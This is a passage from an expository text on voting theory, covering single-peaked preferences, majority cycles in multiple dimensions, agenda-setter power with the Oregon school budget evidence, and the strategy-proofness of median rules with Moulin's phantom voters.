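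A few voters whose preferences don't fit the axis can cause a cycle only if the results are close. Suppose there is a cycle among three options on the axis, with an odd number of voters. One of the end options must beat the middle option and lose to the other end option. Anyone who voted with the majority both times ranks the middle option last. If k voters rank it last, the two majorities have at most k voters in common, so their winning margins add up to at most 2k votes.

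So if Fudd is the only voter with two peaks, he can create a cycle only when both of these votes are decided by a margin of one. In an electorate of 1,001 with 50 voters like him, a cycle would require the two margins to total 100 votes or fewer. A similar check works for the winner. If the median peak of the voters who fit the axis beats every rival in those voters' ballots by a margin larger than the number of voters who don't fit, it is the Condorcet winner for the whole electorate.

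### Requiring single-peaked ballots

If some voters don't fit the axis, a committee could reject any ballot that isn't single-peaked. Conitzer mentions this proposal and calls its merits "somewhat debatable". It guarantees that the ballots produce no majority cycle, but it forces some people to misreport their preferences. He compares it with auctions that forbid certain bids and probably still work better than the alternative.

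The proposal is easiest to defend when people's true preferences form a cycle. Every option then loses to another, so the committee has to settle the matter somehow, and choosing the middle option is no worse than many other ways of doing so. The trouble is that the rule can also overturn a genuine winner. Suppose the three voters' true preferences are:

- Smith: low-medium-high
- Jones: medium-low-high
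- Fudd: high-low-medium

Low spending is the Condorcet winner, beating each alternative by 2 to 1. But the rule doesn't allow Fudd's ballot. If he keeps high as his first choice, he has to submit high-medium-low, and medium then beats low by 2 to 1. The committee adopts medium spending even though two of its three members prefer low to medium. Fudd could prevent this by pretending that low is his favourite, so the rule also gives him a reason to hide his first choice.

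Shortcuts for collecting rankings can also impose single-peakedness without anyone noticing. Asked to choose between the two ends, low and high, Fudd picks high, so the procedure ranks low last. He also picks high over medium, so it records high-medium-low, though Fudd was never asked whether he prefers low to medium. Asking only for peaks gives the same result, since the median of low, medium and high is medium.

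Conitzer also considers choosing the list of options to make single-peaked preferences more likely, but he finds this debatable too. Dropping a half-built tram line that nobody would want can be reasonable, but whoever draws up the list gains influence over the result. It seems better to let people rank the options freely and test those rankings before relying on the median. If collecting everyone's full ranking is too much work, the committee can test rankings from a random sample of people, or ask each person whether there is any option they like less than both of its neighbours.

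## Decisions with more than one issue

Suppose a committee of three is revising last year's budget for roads and parks. Member A wants no changes. B wants $10,000 more for roads, and C wants $5,000 more for roads and $8,660 more for parks. Written as (change for roads, change for parks) in thousands of dollars, the members' ideal points are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 8.66). These points form a triangle with equal sides.

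The simplest assumption is that, of any two outcomes, each member prefers the one closer in a straight line to their ideal point. An outcome that gives roads 3 too much and parks 4 too little is at a distance of 5 from that point, by Pythagoras's theorem. The assumption is strong because it treats a thousand dollars for roads as exactly as important as a thousand for parks, but it makes examples easy to check.

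Black's proof doesn't apply to this committee, because with two issues an alternative can lie in any direction from the median, not only to its left or right.

The theorem still holds along any straight line, as Miller (2007) explains in *In Search of the Uncovered Set*. Each member's favourite point on the line is the one closest to their ideal point, and the median of these favourites beats every other point on the line. If parks have to stay at 0, the favourites for roads are 0, 5 and 10, so (5,0) wins. If roads have to get 5 more, the favourites for parks are 0, 0 and 8.66, so (5,0) wins again. But suppose the committee starts from (5,0) and has to change both budgets by the same amount. A would take 2.5 from each, B would add 2.5 and C would add 4.33. The median is now (7.5,2.5), which beats (5,0). A point is unbeaten only if it is the median on every line through it.

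### Plott's symmetry condition

Charles Plott worked out in 1967 when such a point exists. Loosely, the voters' ideal points must be spread symmetrically around one voter's ideal point (Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues, 2018, *Stopping rules for majority voting*). If the number of voters is odd and no two share an ideal point, this means everyone except the central voter can be paired with someone whose ideal point lies in exactly the opposite direction from the centre. The two don't have to be equally far from it.

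Five members with ideal points (0,0), (10,0), (-4,0), (0,6) and (0,-9) meet the condition. Any move away from (0,0) that brings the outcome closer to one member of a pair takes it further from the other. A rival proposal therefore gets at most one vote from each pair and none from the central member, or at most two votes out of five.

A small change can overturn this result. If the central member's ideal point moves to (1,1), the old winner, (0,0), loses to (0.5,0.5) by 3 to 2. The new ideal point also loses to (0,1) by 3 to 2.

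With three voters, the condition requires the other two voters' ideal points to lie in opposite directions from the central voter's, so all three points must be on a straight line. This line is Black's single axis, except that it can run diagonally across the two issues. The ideal points of A, B and C form a triangle, so every possible budget loses to some other budget.

Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, showed that several other conditions proposed for avoiding cycles do little better when there are many issues, because they fail when voters' tastes differ even modestly. He judged them probably almost as restrictive as requiring unanimity.

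The condition still applies when the electorate is larger. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends it to a continuous distribution of voters. For any range of directions from the unbeaten point, as many voters must want to move in those directions as in the opposite ones.

But a large electorate may come close to having a Condorcet winner. Miller measures how close with the yolk, the smallest circle that meets every median line. A median line has no more than half the ideal points on either side of it. If there is a Condorcet winner, all the median lines pass through it and the yolk has a radius of zero. Miller cites Craig Tovey's finding that, when ideal points are drawn at random from a distribution with a centre, the yolk's expected radius approaches zero as the number of voters grows.

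### A chain of votes

The three-member committee might start with the average of its members' ideal points, the centroid at (5, 2.89), which is equally far from all three. The table shows what can happen if members then keep proposing changes. Each proposal beats the one in the row above it.

| Proposal | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Members who vote for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
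| (5,2.89) | 5.77 | 5.77 | 5.77 | Starting point |
| (5,0) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 8.66 | A and B |
| (9,4) | 9.85 | 4.12 | 6.14 | B and C |
| (0.5,6) | 6.02 | 11.24 | 5.23 | A and C |
| (5.5,-2) | 5.85 | 4.92 | 10.67 | A and B |

The committee ends up cutting parks by 2 thousand dollars, although no member wanted any cut. All three would prefer (5.5,0), which keeps the same increase for roads and leaves parks unchanged. Its distances from A, B and C are 5.50, 4.50 and 8.67, each smaller than the corresponding distance in the last row.

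Every member voted sincerely, and a majority approved every step. A and C prefer the centroid to (5.5,-2), so the committee could also return to where it began. The five proposals therefore form a majority cycle, and every member would agree to replace one of them.

### What McKelvey and Schofield proved

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that this example is typical. If voters judge outcomes by straight-line distance, there are at least two issues, and no point is unbeaten, a chain of majority votes connects any point to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) reaches nearly the same conclusion without assuming that preferences depend on distance. It requires only that each voter's preferences be continuous, so that tiny changes in the outcome don't cause sudden jumps, and that no two voters' preferences coincide over even a small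 region. McKelvey pointed out that whoever sets the agenda could therefore reach almost any outcome, including ones that everyone likes less than some alternative.

The committee of three could thus end up cutting parks by 100 thousand dollars, but only after many votes. According to Miller, one vote can move the outcome away from the centre of the yolk by at most twice the yolk's radius. For this committee, the centre is the centroid and the radius is 2.89 thousand dollars, so each vote can add at most 5.77 thousand dollars to the distance. Getting 100 thousand dollars away from the centroid would take at least 18 votes.

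*Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (Schofield, 1983) shows that, for almost all smooth preferences, there is no unbeaten point when an odd number of voters decide on at least two issues, or an even number decide on at least three. With one more issue in each case, cycles almost always run throughout the space of outcomes.

Even numbers of voters are different, as an example with four voters shows. If their ideal points are the corners of a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross, no rival can beat the crossing point. A rival can win at most one voter from each diagonal, so it can at best tie. If one voter's ideal point shifts slightly, the crossing point shifts too, and the new crossing point is also unbeaten.

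Requiring a larger majority also helps. *Social equilibrium and cycles on compact sets* (Schofield, 1984) shows that when preferences are convex, as distance-based ones are, an unbeaten point exists if the number of issues is at least two below the Nakamura number. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning groups with no member common to all of them.

In a committee of five where three votes win, any two winning groups share a member, but three winning groups may have no member in common. The Nakamura number is therefore 3, and the guarantee covers only one issue, which is Black's case. If four votes are needed, it takes at least five winning groups, each leaving out a different member, to have no member in common. The Nakamura number is then 5, and the guarantee covers three issues.

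McKelvey and Schofield show in *Structural Instability of the Core* that when a proposal needs q of n votes to win, unbeaten points almost never exist once there are at least 2q - n + 1 issues, or one more if the set of possible outcomes has a boundary. For five voters and no boundary, this threshold is two issues when three votes are needed and four issues when four votes are needed.

These theorems describe how majorities rank pairs of outcomes. They don't cover who will make proposals or when a committee will stop voting, and they don't imply that a committee will follow the path they prove exists. Some political scientists nevertheless concluded that "anything can happen" under majority rule, which would leave political science with little to explain.

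Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, thought this reaction exaggerated. They pointed out that an unbeaten option may keep a committee that reaches it without drawing the committee there in the first place. In one of their examples, four voters rank five options, and a change needs three votes:

- Voter 1: A-B-E-C-D
- Voter 2: B-C-E-D-A
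- Voter 3: C-D-E-A-B
- Voter 4: D-A-E-B-C

E is unbeaten, but only because it ties with every other option. The other four options form a cycle in which each beats another by 3 votes to 1. A committee that starts at A can go round this cycle forever without reaching E. So we can't predict much from whether an unbeaten option exists unless we also know the rules for making proposals.

### The uncovered set

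Even when every point loses to some other point, some are worse than others. One point covers another if it beats the other and everything the other beats. For example, (5.5,0) covers (5.5,-2) because everyone prefers it, so it wins any vote that (5.5,-2) would win. The uncovered set contains the points that no other point covers.

Miller proposed the uncovered set in 1980. An outcome belongs to the set if, for every other outcome, it either beats that outcome directly or beats a third one that does. The set never includes an outcome that everyone would agree to replace, and if there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that winner.

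The uncovered set is a partial answer to the claim that anything can happen. Miller notes that several kinds of political competition seem to lead to uncovered outcomes, including elections between two parties that only want to win and votes in which members think ahead. In two dimensions with distance-based preferences, McKelvey showed that the uncovered set fits inside a circle centred on the yolk with four times its radius. Miller's simulations suggest that a circle with a little over twice the yolk's radius is usually large enough.

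The uncovered set can still be too large to settle a decision. When three ideal points form an equilateral triangle, the set is the whole triangle. The last three proposals in the table lie outside it and are excluded, but it includes both the centroid and (5,0). The uncovered set needn't be central, either. Miller discusses calculations by William Bianco, Ivan Jeliazkov and Itai Sened, who used data on the United States House of Representatives and found that the set leaned towards the majority party when the parties were polarized.

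### Committees in the laboratory

Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott tested several theories of committee decisions in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978). They had expected formal models to do badly, but admitted that after a few pilot experiments some of the models "actually appeared to work" (quoted in Hersch and Houser, *From Models to Experiments; James Buchanan and Charles Plott*).

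Each committee of five people had to choose a point on a blackboard. The experimenters gave every member an ideal point and paid them more the closer the committee's choice was to it. Any member could propose a new point, and the committee then voted between it and the current one. The session ended when a majority voted to adjourn.

In one set of sessions the ideal points met Plott's condition, and the committees finished at or near the unbeaten point. In another, the experimenters moved the central member's ideal point slightly, so that no unbeaten point existed. According to Dougherty and colleagues, the committees still finished surprisingly close to the same place. Letting members talk to one another made little difference, but Fiorina and Plott found considerably different results when the payments were much smaller.

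The second result doesn't contradict McKelvey. Moving one ideal point slightly should leave the yolk small, so the outcome could only move away from the centre in small steps. Committees that stopped after a few votes therefore had little chance to go far. Testing whether majority voting wanders when opinions are badly off balance requires more lopsided arrangements of ideal points. Fiorina and Plott also acknowledged that members might behave differently if a decision were one of a series.

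Dougherty and colleagues repeated both arrangements with 245 participants in 49 groups, all starting from a point far from the centre. A participant could earn 18 dollars if the group chose their ideal point, but only about 6.60 dollars for a point 55 units away. Some groups voted on when to adjourn, some had 15 minutes, and some let a chair decide. Giving the chair this decision shifted results in the chair's favour and could more than triple the number of voting rounds. This happened with and without an unbeaten point, so the ideal points alone didn't determine the outcome.

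Even when an unbeaten option exists, committees do not always choose it. McKelvey and Ordeshook report experiments with vote trading in which committees chose it less than half the time.

In *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, Bianco, Lynch and colleagues tested the uncovered set in experiments with groups of 5 and groups of 35. Most outcomes were in or near the set, and when the experimenters moved the set by changing the participants' preferences, the outcomes moved too. However, the groups didn't necessarily settle on one outcome within the set.

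Fairness may explain part of this success. In *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, Sauermann (2021) kept the uncovered set in the same place while varying how fairly the possible outcomes treated the members. He found that concern for others explained the committees' choices much better than the uncovered set did. If so, real committees are steadier partly because their members care about things their ideal points leave out, and a procedure that uses only reported ideal points won't necessarily be as steady.

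### Voting on one issue at a time

A committee's rules can also prevent wandering. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) responded to McKelvey by considering votes on one issue at a time. If every motion may change either roads or parks but not both, (5,0) is stable because it is the median on each issue. The proposal (9,4) would beat it, but the rules don't allow that proposal because it changes both budgets.

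Shepsle calls this kind of outcome a structure-induced equilibrium. The rules about proposals keep it stable, even though a majority would prefer something else. The median theorem applies to each issue, and the winning positions together make up the group's choice.

Deciding each issue separately works best if preferences are separable, meaning that a voter's favourite position on one issue doesn't depend on what happens on the others. Distance-based preferences are separable. But suppose a town votes separately on whether to build a swimming pool and a library. One resident wants only the pool, another wants only the library, and a third wants both. If they vote according to their favourite outcomes, each project passes by 2 to 1. If the first two residents think paying for both would ruin the town, two of the three get the outcome they like least.

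The majority's answers on different issues sometimes contradict each other. A majority may support each of two projects and also a spending limit too low to fund both. *The Condorcet set* examines a procedure that decides issues one after another by majority vote unless earlier decisions force the answer. The result is always consistent, but it can depend on which issue comes first.

Issue-by-issue medians can also make sense when preferences are single-peaked in several dimensions, even if they don't depend on straight-line distance. With such preferences, a voter prefers one outcome to another if, on every axis, the first lies between the second and the voter's ideal point. Chan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Connecting Regions Under Disruptions*, give the example of replacing a broken bridge, where the two issues are the start and end points of the new crossing. People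 on each bank want the crossing to start near them and come out close to the far end of the other side. These preferences are single-peaked on two axes, though not on one.

Even with separable preferences, the result depends on how the committee defines the issues. The three members could vote on the total increase in spending and on how much more roads should get than parks. Their favourite totals are 0, 10 and 13.66, with a median of 10. Their favourite differences are 0, 10 and -3.66, with a median of 0. A total of 10 with no difference means 5 more for each, so the committee chooses (5,5), whereas it chose (5,0) when it voted on roads and parks separately. The members' preferences are the same in both cases, and both ways of defining the issues are reasonable. Without a good reason to prefer one set of issues, it is hard to call the result the group's objective.

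With three or more issues, the issue-by-issue median can be worse for everyone than another outcome. Suppose each member of a three-person committee wants to spend 1 million dollars on a different project and nothing on the other two. Their ideal points are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Two members want to spend nothing on each project, so the median is always zero and the committee chooses (0,0,0), which is a distance of 1 from each ideal point. Spending a third of a million on each project would give (1/3,1/3,1/3), which all three members would prefer because it is about 0.82 from each ideal point.

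This can't happen with two issues, an odd number of voters and distance-based preferences. Suppose an alternative would spend more than the medians on both roads and parks. One majority wants to spend no more than the median on roads, and another wants to spend no more than the median on parks. The two majorities share at least one member, who would vote against the alternative. The same argument works for alternatives in other directions. With three issues there are three majorities, and they may have no member in common, as in the example.

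Whether the median of (0,0,0) is worse depends on how the members weigh several small disappointments against one large one. If they add up the gaps on the three projects, (0,0,0) is 1 away from each ideal point and (1/3,1/3,1/3) is 4/3 away, so of the two, everyone prefers to spend nothing. The median on each issue then also gives the smallest total loss, and no alternative can be better for everyone. But the members' favourite positions on each project are the same either way, so the committee can't tell from those whether it has chosen a package that everyone likes less than another. It would have to ask the members to compare the complete package with alternatives.

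## Pairwise voting and control of the agenda

Who picks the alternatives and how people vote on them affect the outcome, even when there is only one issue and everyone's preferences are single-peaked. Black's theorem assumes pairwise majority votes, but many elections don't compare options in pairs, and many committees vote only on what a chair or an official proposes.

### The squeezed centre

Suppose 40% of voters put a left-wing option first, 25% a centrist option and 35% a right-wing option. Preferences are single-peaked, so everyone on the left and right puts the centre second. The centre beats the left by 60% to 40%, because the right-wing voters side with the centrists. It also beats the right by 65% to 35%, so it is the Condorcet winner.

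Under plurality voting, each person votes for one option and the largest total wins. The left wins with 40%, and the centre comes last.

Some elections instead eliminate the last-placed option and transfer each of its votes to that voter's next choice. The centre still loses because it is eliminated first. The right then wins if more than three in five centrists prefer it to the left, and the left wins if fewer do. The count never includes the second choices of left-wing and right-wing voters, which make up most of the centre's support.

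Voting theorists call this the centre squeeze, and it has happened in real elections. Giving each person two votes doesn't always prevent it. In an example from Calver and colleagues, 61 voters elect two of five candidates, ordered A to E along a line. B and D win with 30 and 31 votes, while C gets only 21, even though C would beat either of them 41 to 20 in a head-to-head vote.

Plurality voting also gives power to whoever draws up the ballot. If a second left-wing option splits the left's vote evenly, the two left-wing options get 20% each and the right wins with 35%. The centre would still beat all three rivals in pairwise votes.

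### The order of the votes

Comparing every pair of ten options takes 45 votes. A committee can instead vote on two options, put the winner against a third, and continue through the list, which takes nine votes.

If the list includes a Condorcet winner and everyone votes sincerely, the order of the votes does not affect the outcome. The Condorcet winner wins the first vote it is in and every vote after that.

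When majority preferences form a cycle, the order of the votes decides which option wins. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as with Condorcet's three voters. An agenda setter who wants A can start with a vote between B and C. B wins that vote and then loses to A. The option that enters last always wins, because the only option that could beat it has already lost.

| First vote | Enters last | Winner if voters are sincere | Winner if voters look ahead |
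|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | A | A | C |
| C against A | B | B | A |
| A against B | C | C | B |

The last column shows what happens when voters know the whole agenda and one another's preferences. In the third row, voter 1, whose ranking is A-B-C, can see that A would lose the final to C, voter 1's worst result. B would beat C, so voter 1 votes for B in the first round despite preferring A. Voter 2 also votes for B, and B wins both votes.

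Voters who look ahead treat the first vote as a choice between final results. In the third row, a vote for A is in effect a vote for C, and a majority prefers B to C. The setter can look ahead too, and to get A now puts B, rather than A, last.

A Condorcet winner still wins when voters look ahead. If it reaches the final vote, a majority chooses it. At any earlier vote where only one result leads to the Condorcet winner, a majority prefers that result. Black's assumption of sincere voting therefore isn't essential for this kind of agenda, as long as voters can predict how later votes will go.

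### Narrowing the list first

A vote can set one option against several. With the 40-25-35 electorate, a chair might first ask whether to adopt the centrist option or move away from it. If people vote for the side that contains their favourite, 75% vote to move away. This eliminates the centrist option, although it would beat either of the others head-to-head.

People might instead vote to avoid the option they like least. Left-wing voters would then choose the centre to keep out the right, and right-wing voters would choose it to keep out the left, so the centre would win overwhelmingly on the same question. The chair's influence therefore depends on how people vote when each side of a question contains several possible outcomes.

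*Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) points out that groups often narrow their choices before applying a fixed procedure, whether through committee reports, by common consent or by leaving it to the chair. Levine and Plott (1975) developed a mathematical model of how the agenda influences a group's choice, applied it to one real decision and tested it in several series of experiments. They argued that this influence has important practical implications. Experiments are useful because they can hold preferences fixed and change only the agenda, which nobody can do with a real decision.

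### One take-it-or-leave-it proposal

An agenda setter has even more power if voters can only accept or reject a single proposal. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied this case in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. Their setter is an official who wants to spend as much as possible, such as a school superintendent who believes that better-funded schools are good for the town. If voters reject the proposal, the status quo takes effect, which is set by law rather than by the setter.

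Let s be the setter's peak, m the median peak and q the status quo, with q < m < s. If everyone prefers whichever outcome is closer to their own peak, then a majority prefers whichever outcome is closer to the median peak.

The status quo is m - q below the median peak. The point equally far above it is m + (m - q), or 2m - q. Every proposal between q and 2m - q is closer to the median peak than the status quo is, so it passes. A higher proposal fails. The setter therefore proposes s if it is low enough to pass, and otherwise goes as high as the voters will allow:

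outcome = min(s, 2m - q)

In the five-member committee with peaks at 10, 20, 40, 70 and 100 thousand dollars, suppose the member at 100 is the setter. If the committee will spend 20 when the proposal fails, the setter can get about 60. If it will spend nothing, the setter can get about 80, twice what the median voter wants. The setter may have to ask for slightly less than 60 or 80, because at exactly those amounts the median voter is indifferent between the proposal and what the committee will spend if it fails.

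A majority of the committee would prefer spending 40 to spending 80. But 40 isn't on the ballot, and the median voter likes spending 80 about as much as spending nothing. Cutting the status quo has therefore raised spending, even though it looks like a way to hold spending down.

Romer and Rosenthal show that a lower status quo never reduces what the setter can get, even if preferences aren't symmetric. Someone who prefers 60 to 20 must also prefer 60 to 0, because 20 lies between 0 and 60 and so can't be their last choice of the three. So any proposal above 20 that would pass against a status quo of 20 would also pass against a status quo of 0.

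Without symmetry, the voter whose approval the setter needs may not be the median voter. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, three voters decide how much to spend on replacing a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the highway department can spend. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a new one so expensive that all three would have preferred a cheaper one.

The old bridge also causes a problem for majority voting without a setter. It isn't a point on the axis of spending on a new bridge, so voters can rank it anywhere. Some of these rankings create a majority cycle even though everyone's preferences over the cost of a new bridge are single-peaked. A test of whether preferences are single-peaked should therefore include the status quo among the options.

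### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing their model on school budgets in Oregon. A district there could spend up to a certain amount without asking the voters, but needed their approval for anything more. The amount depended on what the district had spent in 1916 and grew 6% a year. It varied widely between districts and was often zero, and current officials could not control it.

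Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, examined 111 districts that voted on school budgets for 1971-72. They estimated that the threat to voters became much stronger when the fallback was below about $211 per student, too little to keep the schools open. The threat was credible because some districts had closed their schools for several months after voters rejected a budget. Proposed spending, which averaged $957 per student, was 14.3% higher in districts just below the threshold than in those just above it, after allowing for differences in income, tax costs and the number of students per family.

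Part of the threat depended on voters not knowing about state funding, which gave districts an additional $229 per student on average. Voters behaved as if this money didn't exist, so they thought the fallback was worse than it was. If they had counted the state money, nearly every district would have been above the threshold.

The simplest version of the model fit less well. A setter who knew exactly what voters would accept would never lose, but only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget at the first attempt. Another 25 passed one at the second attempt, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. Above the threshold, a fallback 10% higher was associated with proposals nearly 2% higher, whereas the simplest model predicts they would be no higher. Romer and Rosenthal's later theory allows for either result when turnout is uncertain, so the evidence for the setter's power comes mainly from the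 districts where schools might close.

Setters also made few concessions after a defeat. Of the 42 districts that voted again, 16 proposed the same budget, three asked for more, and only ten cut the proposal by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suggest that as the schools came closer to closing, supporters became more likely to vote and some opponents may have changed their minds.

Districts with low fallbacks may have differed from others in some other way, so a change in the law provides a better test than comparing districts in a single year. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation, if voters rejected the district's proposal. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" sharply limited setters' ability to use a low fallback to get large budgets approved.

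Only some districts behaved like the model's setter. *Political Markets, Property-Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (1996) found that large Oregon districts used low fallbacks to get more than the median voter wanted between 1981 and 1986. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992), a study of 544 New York districts, likewise found that large districts acted more like budget-maximizers, while proposals in small districts were closer to the median voter's demands. The median peak may therefore be a reasonable prediction for a small district even when officials write the proposal.

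### A setter who can keep proposing

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that voters can be worse off when the setter has to win several votes instead of one. In the paper's model, one setter makes a proposal in each of a fixed number of rounds. Whatever wins becomes the status quo for the next round, and the winner of the last round takes effect. Voters look ahead, and the setter can't make binding promises about later proposals.

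In their example, the setter has the ranking W-X-Y-Z, and there are three voters:

- Voter 1: Z-W-X-Y
- Voter 2: X-Y-Z-W
- Voter 3: Y-Z-W-X

The status quo is Z, and there are three rounds. All three voters prefer Z to W, yet the setter can get W.

In the last round, the setter will propose the best option that can beat the current status quo. That option is Y if the status quo is Z, X if it is Y, and W if it is X. Each remaining round therefore lets the setter move one step from Z towards W.

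In the first round, the setter proposes Y. If Y passes, the next two rounds lead to X and then W. If Y fails, Z stays in place, and the next two rounds lead to Y and then X. The first vote therefore decides whether the final outcome is W or X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W, so they vote for Y. They approve X in the second round and W in the third for the same reason.

Voters 1 and 3 would both rather keep Z, but if it survived until the final round, voters 2 and 3 would replace it with Y. Voting without looking ahead wouldn't help either, because a majority prefers each new proposal to the one before it.

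The setter does better here by responding to each vote than by announcing the whole agenda beforehand. If the setter had to fix the agenda in advance, forward-looking voters could limit the result to options that the original status quo doesn't cover. Z covers W because Z beats W and also beats X, the only option that W beats. The best the setter could get would therefore be X.

Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the setter gets their favourite option from every starting point exactly when the options are "manipulable", meaning that for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. If there are finitely many options and nobody is indifferent between any two, the setter needs at most one fewer round than there are options.

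Options on a single axis normally fail this condition, which holds only if the median peak is also the setter's favourite. Between the two peaks, a majority rejects any move towards the setter's peak, and the setter won't propose a move towards the median. In the budget example with a status quo of 0, the setter can get about 80 in one round but can't go higher in later rounds. The voters can't use the extra rounds to hold out for 40, because the setter could still get about 80 in the last one.

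With three or more issues and preferences based on straight-line distance, almost every arrangement of ideal points is manipulable, even if the voters largely agree and the setter wants something very different. With two issues, an arrangement is not manipulable whenever the setter's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points. A setter can therefore gain by adding other issues to a decision on one or two, including an issue on which the status quo is already what the setter wants.

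Adding money that the setter can redistribute has the same effect. If any voter receives more than the minimum, the setter can propose taking some of that voter's money and sharing it among everyone else. All but one of the voters gain, so the proposal has a majority. Under simple majority rule, the setter can then get their favourite outcome within three rounds.

But the number of rounds has to be limited. Ali and colleagues cite two earlier studies of negotiations without a deadline, which found that the chance to reopen any decision severely restricts the setter. A setter may therefore want several rounds and a firm deadline.

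### Limiting the setter's power

The most direct safeguard is to let anyone propose an amendment. If the setter asks for 80, a member can propose the median, 40, which wins that vote and any later one. Ali and colleagues find that when only the setter can make proposals, the setter can still dictate the result under several different voting procedures.

If the setter can make the final proposal and nobody can offer an alternative, the committee is back to take-it-or-leave-it voting unless it has already moved the status quo to the median. With several issues, open amendment also permits the chains of majority votes that McKelvey described, so the committee may need to restrict each amendment to one issue.

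A status quo closer to the median peak limits the setter more, even if the setter keeps control of proposals. In the symmetric model, the outcome can't be further from the median peak than the status quo is. With a median peak of 40 and a status quo of 35, a setter who wants to spend more can get at most 45.

Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that voters can be better off if an official may spend some money without their permission. If our committee's setter can spend 30 without a vote, the most that can pass is about 50, compared with about 80 if the setter needs approval for every dollar. The members with peaks at 10, 20 and 40 all prefer 50 to 80. For the same reason, they warn that "zero-base budgeting", which makes agencies justify their spending from zero, could strengthen the agencies it was meant to restrain.

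Last year's budget isn't always a neutral status quo. If a setter who wants more spending got 80 last year, a fallback of 80 keeps spending at that level or higher, since the setter has no reason to propose a cut. It would be better for someone with no stake in the result to set the fallback, using an estimate of the median peak made before anyone knows what the setter will propose.

Voters can also have a right to add options to the ballot, which works best with pairwise votes. Under pairwise voting, if the number of voters is odd and preferences remain single-peaked on the longer list, either the old winner still beats every other option, or the new option replaces it because a majority prefers the new one. Under plurality voting, an extra option can split a group's support, so that an option most people like less wins.

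Adding an option to the list also has to be easy. Romer and Rosenthal note that producing a new alternative can be costly even where citizens can put their own measures on the ballot, as in California. If few people can afford to do so, most of the power stays with whoever writes the original list, such as a school board or a company choosing which answers people compare when it trains an AI system. A low signature requirement, or a rule that any option proposed by a small random sample of voters goes on the list, would make it harder to leave out the median peak.

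## Collecting honest reports of people's peaks

A committee can ask every member to write down their peak and adopt the median, instead of holding a series of votes. If preferences are single-peaked and the number of members is odd, the median is the option that would have won every pairwise vote. Someone still has to choose the axis and the range of permitted answers, but nobody can keep the median peak off the agenda.

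This only works if members answer honestly, and a member who expects the budget to come out too low may be tempted to report more than they want.

### Why exaggerating doesn't help

If the committee takes the mean of the reported peaks, members can gain by exaggerating. Suppose the true peaks are 10, 20, 40, 70 and 100 thousand dollars, which have a mean of 48. If the member whose peak is 100 reports 360 instead, the mean rises to exactly 100. The member whose peak is 10 has less influence, because reporting zero while the others report honestly lowers the mean only to 46.

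Under the median, the member at 100 gets 40 with any report of 40 or more. A report below 40 lowers the median, to 20 at the lowest. The member at 10 gets 40 with any report up to 40, and a report above 40 raises the median, to 70 at the highest. The member at 20 is in the same position as the member at 10, and the member at 70 is in the same position as the member at 100. The member at 40 already has their favourite.

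The general proof varies one voter's report while everyone else's stay fixed. With an odd number of voters, the others are even in number, so two of their reports are in the middle, a lower one L and a higher one H. If the voter reports a position between L and H, that position is the median. If they report something below L, the median is L, and if they report something above H, it is H. So the voter can get any outcome from L to H and nothing else.

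A voter who reports honestly always gets the best of these outcomes. If their peak is between L and H, the outcome is the peak itself. If their peak is above H, the outcome is H, and every other outcome they could get is further below the peak. The same argument works in reverse if their peak is below L. For the member at 100, L is 20 and H is 40.

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. The proof doesn't depend on the other voters being honest, so a voter who knows what they reported still can't gain by misreporting.

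Under the median rule, lying never gets a member a better result than honesty, but it often gets the same one. The member at 100 could write 500 to make a point, and the result would still be 40. This exaggeration does no harm unless the committee also uses the reports for something else, such as measuring how divided its members are.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Few rules are strategy-proof when people may hold any preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, and under which at least three options can win, is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation.

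The Borda count, for example, is easy to manipulate. Suppose two voters rank four options A-B-C-D and a third ranks them B-A-C-D. A beats B by 8 points to 7. If the third voter instead reports B-C-D-A, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

The theorem does not rule out the median because the median only has to work for single-peaked preferences. Fudd, who ranked high first, low second and medium last, could gain by reporting low when the other two members reported low and medium. In the proof's notation, L is low and H is medium. Fudd's peak is above H, but he prefers L to H, which single-peaked preferences do not allow.

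Even with single-peaked preferences, voters can manipulate some rules by reporting a false ranking. In the Borda example, the three true rankings and the false one are all single-peaked on the axis A-B-C-D.

### Moulin's theorem and phantom voters

Some rules similar to the median are also strategy-proof. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules that use only people's reported peaks and identified all those that are strategy-proof, anonymous and efficient. A rule is anonymous if any two voters could swap ballots without changing the outcome. It is efficient if it never picks an option when everyone would prefer another, so on a line the outcome has to lie between the lowest and highest peaks.

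With n voters, these rules all take the median of the n reported peaks and n - 1 phantom voters, which are fixed positions that the designer adds to the reports. Five members need four phantoms, which makes nine positions, and the outcome is the fifth lowest. The table shows what happens to our committee when every phantom is at one end of the range.

| Phantoms at the bottom | Phantoms at the top | Outcome | Members who must want at least that much |
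|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 3 |
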